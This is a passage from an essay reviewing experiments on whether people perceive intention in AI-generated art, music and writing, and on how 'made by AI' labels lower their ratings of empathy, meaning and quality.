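Some researchers avoid the word "intention" and ask people who made the work. *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments* (Chang and Jing, 2026) describes a blind-listening experiment in which 71 music students heard 18 short melodies. Chang composed six, a generator trained on Chang's songs produced another six, and the last six were generator output that Chang had revised. After each melody, the students chose whether it was the work of a human composer, AI or a collaboration between the two.

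Participants attributed 45% of Chang's own melodies to a human, and 32% of the generator's. Guessing would give 33%. Across all three kinds, they were right about 38% of the time, though their confidence averaged 4.6 out of 7.

This test was hard, however, because the students had to distinguish Chang from an imitation of Chang. Every melody also used the same virtual instrument, so there were no cues from a performer's touch or a singer's breath. The students might do better with a full song from a commercial music generator.

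The students also gave higher ratings for beauty, quality and feeling to melodies they took for human work, even among the six that came straight from the generator. Chang and Jing call this a bias in perception. But the students could equally have liked a melody first and then concluded that a person must have written it. If so, saying that a human made it partly expresses approval, and it would be a mistake to assume the students had noticed somebody's intention.

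The results for poetry were even closer to chance. *Creating a digital poet* tested poems that the language model GPT-4 wrote after a seven-month workshop in Hebrew, in which the researchers set a poetic principle, criticized the model's drafts and had it revise them. Fifty humanities students and graduates each judged three of its poems and three by established poets. They called the poets' work human 54% of the time and the model's 52%.

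The model had a good deal of human help with these poems. The researchers' taste guided the workshop, and they chose 18 of the model's 30 poems for the test, partly to avoid near-duplicates. Someone also recorded readings of the poems for the experiment, and had to decide where to pause and which words to stress. If participants heard some purpose in the model's poems, some of it may have been real, but it came from the researchers or the reader.

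People also mistake human work for machine work. Participants attributed 46% of the established poets' poems to a machine. The music students thought that AI had written or helped to write more than half of Chang's own melodies, and most of the first guesses about the Art Basel paintings were "computer." People had made all of these works, very likely with definite intentions. The participants were probably more suspicious than usual because the researchers had just raised the possibility of a machine. Still, whether a work seems purposeful or empty doesn't prove whether anyone meant something by it.

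Guessing who made a whole work also gives people little information about its details. A magazine reader who correctly guesses that an AI model drew the lighthouse still doesn't know whether there was a reason for the suitcase or the torn label. Researchers could test whether people can recognize planned details by using image models that write plans. They could show people only the pictures, ask which details were planned, and check the answers against the plans. If people did better than chance, the look of a detail would be some guide to whether there was a reason for it. If not, readers would have to rely on other evidence, such as the story beside the picture.

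### Whether a robot can make art without being an artist

People's impressions of a particular picture may not match their beliefs about machines in general. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Make Art?*, Mikalonytė and Kneer (2022) asked about those beliefs without showing any pictures. Participants read a short story about either a person or an autonomous robot in an art studio. In one version, the person or robot "decides to create a piece of art" and splashes paint onto a canvas. In another, they accidentally knock the paint over while cleaning up. The result looks like an abstract painting in the first experiment (254 participants) and like a fairly realistic local landscape in the second (257 participants).

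Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether the painting was art and whether an artist had made it. They also rated whether its maker had wanted to make a painting, had believed they were making one, and had made it intentionally.

Participants were nearly as willing to call the robot's painting art as the person's. The gap was a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary) for the abstract painting, and there was no significant gap for the landscape. But participants were much less willing to call the robot an artist than the person, by about 1.2 standard deviations in both experiments, which is very large for a study of this sort.

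Intention seems to account for some of this. The more a participant thought that the painting was intentional, the more likely they were to call its maker an artist, but the link with calling the painting art was weaker. Participants were also reluctant to attribute any intention to the robot. Even when the story said that the robot had decided to make art, their average agreement that it had made the abstract painting intentionally was not significantly above the middle of the scale. Perhaps they took "decides" only in the sense that a chess program decides on a move.

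Participants in Mikalonytė and Kneer's study agreed at least moderately that a landscape could be art even if someone had made it by accidentally spilling paint. Kraaijeveld saw no reason to count an accidental splash on a sidewalk as an artwork. People may ordinarily use the word "art" more loosely, or a spill that happens to produce a realistic landscape may be so astonishing that they want to give it some title. Mikalonytė and Kneer don't think such intuitions should settle the philosophical question, but their results suggest that people can call a generated picture "art" without crediting the machine with an intention.

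The questions covered whether the robot intended to make a painting, which is a categorial intention, but not whether it meant anything by the landscape. Both experiments also predate ChatGPT's release, and people who now spend their days instructing AI agents might be more or less willing to attribute intention to the robot.

These participants doubted the intentions of a robot that had decided to paint, while Demmer's participants almost always found some intention in pictures from a random-number program. The two findings don't necessarily conflict. The first group had to judge a machine, and most people have opinions about what machines can do. Demmer's participants had a picture in front of them and could answer by imagining what somebody would have meant by it, much as Vlaad recommends with the postulated author, without asking whether the program meant it.

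## How being told that a machine made a work changes its interpretation

Suppose the magazine credits its picture of the lighthouse keeper to an illustrator in half the copies and prints "image generated by AI" in the same small type in the other half. If the two groups of readers judge the picture differently, the credit must be the reason, since the picture is identical.

In most experiments on beliefs about a work's origin, researchers show everyone the same work but tell some people that a person made it and others that a machine did. The resulting change in people's judgments is called the label effect. Demmer's study of random patterns and Steinbeis and Koelsch's brain-scan study both used this design.

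The design rules out differences in quality, which make it hard to learn much from comparing a real painting with a generated one. But a reader who sees the word "AI" may draw several conclusions at once: that nobody meant anything by the suitcase, that the picture took ten seconds to make, or that a company trained its model on artists' work without paying them. Any of these could lower the reader's opinion of the picture, but only the first is about intention.

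In *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, De Rooij (2025) combined many studies of how people respond to pictures when they know AI was involved. On average, knowing this had a small negative effect on what people perceived in a picture (16 results from six studies) and on their emotions and how they valued it (94 results from 27 studies). It had a moderate negative effect on knowledge and meaning (49 results from 26 studies).

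Psychologists usually call an effect small if it is about a fifth of a standard deviation and moderate if it is about half a standard deviation. If a label had no effect, 50% of the people who thought a person made the picture would rate it above the average rating from people who thought AI made it. With a small effect, that share is about 58%, and with a moderate one, about 69%.

So the label seems to matter most for meaning, as you'd expect if it interfered with people's attempts to make sense of a picture. But results varied a lot between studies, depending partly on the participants' age, the style of the art, the source of the images and the setting in which people saw them. A good deal of variation remained after de Rooij allowed for these factors. De Rooij concluded that the bias probably isn't a fixed feature of how people respond to art.

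### A glance and a longer look

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Where does the bias begin?*, tested whether labelling a picture as human-made or generated matters more when people think about the picture than when they only glance at it. They generated 200 paintings with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image and collected 200 by human painters. More than 240 participants, paid according to their accuracy, looked at pairs and tried to spot the generated painting. The researchers kept 94 generated paintings that people couldn't reliably pick out. The main experiments used only these, so all the "human" labels were false.

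In the first experiment, 65 people saw the paintings in pairs, one labeled as human-made and the other as AI-generated. In the second, 126 students saw one painting at a time, each after clicking a button to confirm its label. One group kept a four-digit number in mind, saw each painting for half a second and had 2.5 seconds to rate it. The other group had nothing to remember and looked at each painting for at least five seconds. In the third, 127 people looked at each painting for at least five seconds, and some also read a short caption. Everyone rated how much they liked each painting, from 1 to 7.

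| How people saw the paintings | Labeled human | Labeled AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| In pairs, side by side | 5.29 | 4.87 | 0.42 |
| Half a second, with a number to remember | 5.39 | 5.27 | 0.11 |
| At least five seconds, thinking about meaning | 5.24 | 4.79 | 0.45 |
| At least five seconds, no caption | 5.17 | 4.77 | 0.40 |
| At least five seconds, with a caption | 5.41 | 5.29 | 0.12 |

(The researchers calculated the gaps before rounding.) None of these gaps is very large. In the first experiment, people liked paintings of recognizable things 0.84 points more than abstract ones, twice the effect of the label. But in the second experiment, the gap was four times as large after a long look as after a glance.

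Wang and colleagues think this happens because people who take time over a picture try to work out what its maker meant. The AI label leads them to presume that there was no intention, so their effort seems wasted and they like the picture less. People who only glance at it haven't started looking for a meaning, so the label disappoints them less. A viewer of the generated kitchen, for example, might spend a minute on the empty chair and then feel foolish on learning that a machine made the picture. Wang and colleagues call their explanation speculative, and they didn't ask participants whether they perceived any intention.

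The instructions are a problem for this explanation. The researchers told the slower group to think about "the intended creative meaning" of each painting. That is awkward for somebody who has just clicked a button marked "AI," and it could have made people mark a picture down for lacking something they wouldn't otherwise have looked for. The groups also answered slightly different questions, because the fast group's instructions mentioned "visual appeal." They differed too in viewing time, in the number they had to remember and in the deadline for answering.

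The wording probably didn't create the gap, though. Wang and colleagues describe no instruction about intended meaning in the other two experiments, and the gap there was still about 0.4 when there was no caption. That seems to be roughly the normal size with these pictures, and hurrying people seems to make it smaller.

Hurrying would probably weaken other reasons for disliking AI pictures too. A person who objects to how companies train their models needs a moment to remember the objection, which is hard while silently repeating 4-7-1-9. The experiment is good evidence that the label affects people mostly through thought rather than immediate distaste, but those thoughts could be about almost anything.

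### Captions that offer a meaning

The captions in the third experiment were about 30 words long. GPT-4 wrote them and the researchers edited them, removing any mention of an artist or of what anyone intended. Each caption described something visible, suggested a possible meaning and invited people to look more closely. For example, the caption for a painting of a figure alone in a snowy forest pointed out dim lights in a distant town and said that the grays and bright flecks "may evoke stillness or longing." Each painting had the same caption under either label.

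With captions, the gap in liking between pictures labeled as human-made and those labeled as AI-generated fell from 0.40 to 0.12. Liking rose by about half a point for the pictures labeled as AI-generated and about a quarter of a point for those labeled as human-made, though the smaller increase could have been chance. The captions made the pictures more interesting but hardly changed how pleasant people found them at first sight.

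Wang and colleagues take the fact that captions offering a meaning helped as support for their account, which is that viewers dislike AI pictures because they can't find a meaning in them. The evidence is weaker for their theory that captions help by making pictures more interesting. The gap in interest between the two labels shrank from 0.31 to 0.15, but this change wasn't statistically significant. For pictures labeled as AI-generated, a statistical analysis traced about 0.17 points of the gain in liking to interest and 0.10 to pleasantness. Only the figure for interest was clearly above zero, but the two weren't clearly different from each other.

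There was also no group with uninformative captions, so it's unclear whether the suggested meanings caused the effect. Any caption is a sign that somebody thought the picture was worth writing about, much like the mounting and title that Vlaad's curator gives a piece of driftwood. It also gives viewers something to think about besides the label. A third group that read 30 words about the size of the canvas and the names of the colors would have helped separate these possibilities.

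If the suggested meanings caused the result, it supports the view that a picture can mean something without a maker's intention. The captions didn't supply an intention, and viewers seem to have accepted "stillness or longing" anyway. But the captions gave them that meaning, so the experiment doesn't show that a person who sees an AI label will look for a meaning when there is no caption.

### Stories and ideas

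How much someone likes a picture is separate from how they interpret it. A viewer could take the packed suitcase as a sign of departure whether the picture is credited to a person or an AI, but like it less when it's credited to an AI. Some experiments have come closer to measuring interpretation.

In their second study, Wu and Holmes asked listeners after each piano clip whether they had imagined a story. On average, listeners imagined one for 57% of the clips labeled as human-composed and 50% of those labeled as AI-composed, and they rated the stories slightly less engaging under the AI label (3.23 against 3.42 on a six-point scale). Whether a person or an AI had actually composed the clip made no detectable difference.

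Wu and Holmes also have some of the best evidence that intention is involved, because listeners in both of their studies rated how much intention they heard in the music. In the first study, which had no labels, people who thought a person had composed a piece were more likely to imagine a story. That link disappeared when the researchers controlled for how much intention people heard, but the intention people heard still predicted stories when the researchers controlled for who people thought the composer was. This is what we'd expect if believing a person composed a piece leads listeners to hear intention in it, and hearing intention leads them to imagine a story.

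The order could also be reversed. The researchers asked about stories before they asked about intention, and someone who has just pictured a chase through a forest may well conclude that the music was meant to express something. Wu and Holmes describe this part of their analysis as exploratory. In two smaller studies, they replaced the bare labels with longer accounts of how an AI system had produced the music. The differences were in the same direction but mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

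In *Human creativity versus artificial intelligence*, Cunningham, Radvansky and Brockmole (2025) showed 92 students 24 biblical scenes made with OpenAI's DALL-E 2. They chose religious pictures because people would be especially unlikely to credit a machine with faith. Half the students believed the pictures came from a college course called "Picturing the Bible," and the other half knew an AI had made them. The first group found the pictures more sincere and more moving, and thought they communicated ideas better. The two groups did not differ reliably in how beautiful, original or immersive they found the pictures.

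The drop in communication is interesting because both groups saw a title taken from the prompt before each picture, so they knew they were looking at, for example, the Tower of Babel. The students in the AI group apparently felt that the picture conveyed less about the subject, or were reluctant to say that a machine had communicated anything.

The researchers also tracked the students' eyes. The two groups were much alike in the number and length of their glances, how widely they looked around the picture, and the size of their pupils. So the students seem to have examined the pictures equally closely and then judged them differently. However, each picture stayed on the screen for ten seconds, and the students couldn't move on early as they might in a gallery. An unplanned analysis suggested that students spent more time on the faces when they thought a person had made the picture. If that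 holds up, the label may affect which details people use to interpret a scene.

None of these experiments compared what people thought the work meant. In their first study, Wu and Holmes asked participants to describe the stories they imagined, but dropped the question when they introduced labels. An AI label may therefore make people less willing to interpret a work but have little effect on the interpretations of those who do.

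### Empathy for the people in a picture

*AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* (Petrova, 2026) describes five experiments by Michael White and Rebecca Ponce de Leon, with more than 1,500 participants. In one of them, visitors at two art museums saw pictures of suffering people, such as miners and survivors of natural disasters. AI had generated all the pictures, but the researchers told half the visitors that they were by an artist named Jamie Kendricks. Those visitors reported more empathy for the people in the pictures. The result was similar when the researchers used paintings made by people.

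In an office lobby, people who thought AI had made a painting of disaster survivors were less likely to give part of their payment to charity. Across several experiments, people who thought AI had made the art felt less awe, and a statistical analysis linked this to their lower empathy. In the last experiment, people found a painting of tsunami survivors less vast, and less of a challenge to how they saw the world, when they believed AI had generated it.

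White and Ponce de Leon's explanation is that art lets people enter somebody else's view of the world, and that this fails when the work expresses nobody's view. That may be right, but the AI label also changes what viewers can assume about the subject. A painter who shows tsunami survivors may have met some, or at least worked from photographs of them. Viewers of a generated picture may suspect that the people in it never existed, and it's reasonable to feel less for invented people. This second explanation concerns the picture's link with real events, so it would apply even if the person who typed the prompt had intended every detail. It works less well for the experiment with poems about love, nature or family, in which the AI label also reduced awe and empathy.

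### The label effect in music

In an early pair of experiments on music, the effect of saying that an AI made a piece depended on what listeners were asked. For *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork*, Agudo, Arrese and colleagues (2022) played 250 people a piece composed and performed by an AI. Half were told this, and the rest were told only that it was by "an artist." On scales from 0 to 10, the AI label lowered the sensitivity people attributed to the artist from 6.90 to 5.53, and their rating of the piece's quality from 7.33 to 6.33. The emotion they felt fell only from 5.58 to 5.18, which could have been chance. A longer questionnaire about emotions did show a difference, but it was small and significant only on a one-sided test.

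In an earlier experiment with 249 people, the same researchers used a video of an AI improvising on the piano while it painted. The label reduced both sensitivity and emotion, but sensitivity fell about twice as much (from 5.84 to 4.03) as emotion (from 4.09 to 3.17).

At the end of the experiment with 250 people, the researchers told everyone the opposite of what they had first said about who made the piece. People who had believed the artist was human now rated the artist as less sensitive, but reported as much emotion as before. People who had believed AI made the piece didn't raise their rating of the artist's sensitivity when they heard that a person had made it.

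This resembles the case of a viewer who is moved by the empty chair and only later learns that a generator made the picture. It suggests that learning a machine made a work changes what people think of the artist more than what they say they felt. But the emotion question was about an experience that was already over, and participants had already answered it once. They may have seen no reason to change their answer, even if they would have felt less on a second hearing.

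Not all later experiments find that the label lowers ratings. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* covers 18 studies of listeners, several of which used identical recordings under different labels. Ansani and colleagues had 120 people watch and listen to classical piano performances by either a human pianist or, supposedly, an autonomous AI piano. The sound was the same, but people liked it less, found it less engaging and rated its quality lower when they believed an AI was playing. This belief made little or no difference to how stirred up they felt.

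Shank and colleagues found a clear drop in liking when they labeled classical excerpts as AI-composed, but no consistent drop for electronic music. Chia and colleagues gave 64 people eight AI-generated pop songs with randomly assigned labels. Most ratings didn't depend on the label, but the songs labeled as AI-generated scored higher for positive emotion.

These exceptions are hard to explain by the absence of intention alone, since an AI-composed dance track would lack intention as much as an AI-composed sonata. Perhaps listeners don't look for a message in dance music, in which case the absence of intention would matter only for works in which people expect a message. Or they may already associate electronic music with machines, so the label doesn't surprise them. We can't tell from these experiments which explanation is right because the researchers didn't measure what listeners were looking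 for.

### Writing, and people who write with AI

The largest set of experiments used stories and poems. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. ChatGPT wrote most of the texts, and labels credited them either to AI or to a person. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that the AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, so a story that would have scored 5 out of 7 might score 4.7.

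The researchers tried several ways to eliminate the effect. According to their *Online Appendix*, neither switching from first person to third person nor switching from poetry to prose reliably reduced it. The penalty was smaller for stories about aliens in one experiment, but not in the next.

In an experiment with 3,590 people, some judged a story's artistry and others its objective quality and coherence. If people marked down stories labelled as AI-written because they looked for what an artist meant and found nothing, the penalty should have been smaller for those judging quality and coherence, but it wasn't. In another experiment, some participants first read an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities. The article didn't reduce the penalty, even though the researchers had checked beforehand that it raised people's opinion of those abilities. Giving the AI a name, a gender and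 a picture made the penalty larger in one experiment.

Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, reports that readers judged a story just as harshly when told that a person had used AI as a tool as when told that AI had written it alone. The researchers tested both generated stories and award-winning stories by human writers. A person who uses a tool can have intentions, so if readers objected only to a lack of intention, they should have judged the story less harshly when told that a person was involved.

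A defender of the intention account could answer that readers imagined somebody who typed one line, accepted the result and so intended very little of the story. The experiments would have been more informative if the label had described what the person did, for example that she wrote the plot, rejected thirty drafts and rewrote the ending herself.

What people say about AI writing may differ from what they do. Abel gave 654 people a short story labeled as written by either AI or a human, and asked how much they would pay, or how much work they would do, to finish reading it. People rated the story's content lower when it was labeled as AI-written, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay and work as much for the ending as those given the human label. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

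### Beliefs about machine minds

If people value generated art less because they think machines can't intend anything, then the label should bother people less if they think more highly of machine minds. Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025), in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, provide some evidence on this, though they set out to study whether seeing AI art makes people more inclined to think that AI has a mind.

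Researchers divided 470 Americans into three groups. People in the first group each saw a Midjourney picture credited to AI, people in the second each saw one of the same pictures credited to a fictional artist, Mika J. Baker, and people in the third saw no picture. Appreciation, which included how meaningful people found the picture, averaged 4.32 out of 7 under the AI label and 4.93 under Baker's name. All three groups then rated AI's capacity for planning and self-control, which psychologists call agency, and its capacity for feelings. The ratings averaged about 2.8 for agency and 1.4 for feelings. They didn't differ significantly between the groups, so seeing one attractive picture evidently didn't persuade people that the machine behind it had a mind.

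Among people who thought AI had made their picture, those who credited AI with more agency hardly appreciated the picture more. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between crediting AI with feelings and appreciating the picture was 0.18, which is weak but probably not due to chance. Together with the article about AI's emotional abilities, this counts a little against the idea that people rate AI art lower because they doubt that AI can form plans.

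This is only weak evidence, because the agency score came from two general questions whose answers were not closely related. Someone can doubt that AI has self-control and still think it put a suitcase in the picture for a reason. Since nearly everyone gave AI a very low score for feelings, the study also couldn't show how someone who really believed AI has feelings would respond to its art.

### Effort, creativity and ethics

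Several other explanations fit the label effect about as well as missing intention does, and the simplest is effort. People tend to value things more when they think someone worked hard on them, and most assume that AI works quickly and easily. When Raj and colleagues statistically controlled for how much effort readers thought the story had taken in one of the writing experiments, the penalty reversed, and readers preferred the story labeled as AI's.

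In several experiments, ratings of authenticity and emotion, like ratings of effort, could account for much of the penalty. Dolan reports that authenticity did so most consistently across the series. Readers gave all these ratings themselves, mostly by answering a single question for each. A reader who is unimpressed by a story will probably rate it low on effort, authenticity and everything else, so we can't tell from the analysis which judgment came first.

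Judgments of authenticity may partly be judgments about intention. Agudo and colleagues describe a 2019 study by A. S. Jago that separated two kinds of authenticity. When people thought an algorithm had made a work, they still accepted it as a genuine example of art but were less inclined to think it reflected its maker's values or motives. Roughly, then, the label removes the semantic intention but leaves the categorial one in place, or makes it unnecessary.

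The label may also offend people who believe that only humans can be creative. Petrova mentions research by Kobe Millet and colleagues in which people with this belief felt less awe at art labeled as AI-made and appreciated it less. In music, Dunham and colleagues found that such people reacted more negatively to the AI label than others did. This belief isn't quite the same as thinking that machines lack intentions, since a person can do something intentionally, such as copying out an invoice, without being creative.

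Dolese (2026), in *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, argues that most people see effort, inspiration and intention as belonging together. In this account, people value a painting partly by imagining how somebody made it, from a first idea through a struggle with the materials to the finished picture. They can't fully imagine this for generated art, and they respond with anger or unease. Dolese presents this as a theory, not an experimental result. If it's right, the label effect may depend on all three ingredients together rather than on any one of them.

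Ethical objections are different because they don't depend on how anyone interprets the picture. The people who signed the petition against the library residency in Calgary didn't need to look at Paul Freeman's insects to object to how companies had trained the models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such objections are legitimate but didn't measure them. The captions are slight evidence against ethics being the main cause in their experiments, since a sentence about stillness or longing doesn't compensate any artists, though it could have distracted people from the issue. Researchers could test the role of ethics directly by telling some participants that the company had paid for all its training pictures.

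Some of the effect might also come from the experiments themselves, because putting a "human" picture next to an "AI" picture invites people to favor one. In *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues (2025) found that people tended to prefer human art when they had to choose between two works, but ratings of single works didn't reliably show this preference.

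Comparison can't fully explain the gap. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, it was about the same when people saw the pictures one at a time, although each person still saw both labels in turn. Malecki and colleagues showed each participant only one picture with one label, and still found a gap of 0.61 points. Part of that gap might come from Mika J. Baker's birth year and Dartmouth education, which gave people a particular person to imagine, so the gap might have been smaller with an unnamed artist.

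### What an experiment on intention would need

None of these label experiments isolates intention, because changing the label from "human" to "AI" also changes the perceived effort, creativity and ethics. Wu and Holmes come closest, since they asked people how much intention they heard, but they didn't vary intention separately from the label. Mikalonytė and Kneer's stories about the art studio did vary the maker and the intention separately, but their participants saw no picture and judged whether the painting was art, not what it meant.

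A better experiment could combine the two methods, using the picture of the kitchen at dawn. Some viewers would read that a painter pushed the chair back to show that somebody had died, and others that a painter copied the room from a photograph without thinking about the chair. Two more groups would read that a user made the picture with an AI generator. One group would read that she asked for the empty chair in memory of her father, and the other that she typed "a kitchen at dawn" and took the first result. To control for effort, all four descriptions could say that the work took an afternoon, which the last user spent on the frame.

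The researchers would then ask everyone what the chair means and how sure they are. If intention is what matters, the daughter's generated picture should do about as well as the painter's deliberate one, and the copied photograph should do badly even though a person painted it. The results on writing with AI suggest that the daughter's picture would still do worse because a machine made it. But those readers rated how good a story was, and they might have answered differently if asked what it was about.
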